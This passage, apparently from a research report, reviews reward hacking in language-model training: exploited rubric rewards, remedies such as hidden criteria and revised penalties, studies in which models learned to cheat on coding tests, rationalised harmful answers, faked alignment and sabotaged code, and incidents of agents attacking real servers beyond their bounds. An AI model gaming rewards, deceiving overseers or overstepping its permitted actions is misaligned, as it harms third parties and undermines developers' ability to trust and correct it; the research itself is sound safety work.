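Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, and nearly every story in the creative-writing task came to contain the word "galactic". The researchers also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 pairs of answers that illustrated the bad habits in counselling, but the policy then exploited mostly different habits.

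The table compares the two remedies. "Best" is the highest score during training, and "late" is the average near the end. The scores come from stronger judges or outside tests, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Remedy and task | Best without it | Late without it | Best with it | Late with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding about 50% of criteria, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
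| Hiding about 50% of criteria, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| Revised penalties, counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Revised penalties, creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the ordinary model's best score was 10 points higher than the late-training score of the model with hidden criteria, so a developer would have done better by training the ordinary model and stopping at its peak. Stopping early would not have matched the revised penalties, because even the late scores with them were higher than the best scores without them.

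It is hard to know when to stop training early, because the training reward keeps rising. The point where a stronger judge's scores peak can show when to stop. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, but it is needed only for occasional checks. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no other judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely the same model is to write those answers without the rubric. When this gap stops shrinking, training has probably stopped teaching the model what the rubric asks for. In their four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

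Hiding criteria requires no extra judging, but the revised penalties require a judge to read every answer once more. Penalties also come late by design, because a habit has to appear in several answers before anyone can write a rule against it.

### Why training can change more than pay does

Training changes the parameters that produce all of a model's behaviour, so a habit that earned reward on coding tasks can appear in other work, and it remains in every copy of the model after the rewards end. By contrast, a digger whom a museum pays for each skull fragment has a reason to smash skulls only while the offer lasts, and the offer gives her no reason to lie to her family.

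Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether teaching a model good rules protects it when later training rewards cheating. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained some copies to follow a short constitution that told them to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. They then trained the models on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. To measure cheating, they used new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a program could pass only by cheating.

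The ordinary model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it. But these models still cheated less than the ordinary model on written tasks that looked nothing like the coding ones.

Another experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The constitution slowed the rise in harmful answers, but after 120 steps the models that had it gave them about as often as the ordinary model. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, these models argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The ordinary model argued this way in 34 per cent of cases.

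The best-known study of how far such habits spread is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through extra documents or the prompt, and then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code, none of which had been rewarded. Because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks worked, the study shows that learning to cheat can lead to other bad behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

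Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks that used tools. Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting all worked better. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in these tasks. The model kept cheating, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared, plausibly because a model with permission to cheat isn't learning to break rules.

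Permission to cheat may have to be part of the task to work. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jose and Stastny in which documents that described cheating as acceptable did not prevent wider misconduct once a model had learned to cheat. Penalising only the visible signs of cheating can teach a model to hide it.

### What is known about frontier systems

Apart from Anthropic's study, the training experiments in this section used models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading systems of 2026. Baldo and colleagues name DeepSeek and Kimi among the larger developers that use rubric rewards, but these experiments don't show whether those companies' models have the same faults. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, OpenAI now penalises long answers when it reports HealthBench scores. That makes padding less useful for raising a published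 score, but it doesn't show what OpenAI rewards in training.

Frontier models have broken rules that they could state. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. A Claude model from Anthropic kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewarding rule-breaking in training could be one factor in such incidents. Their experiments make this plausible, but the researchers did not examine how either company trained its models. A proper test would compare the same system trained with and without the faulty rewards.
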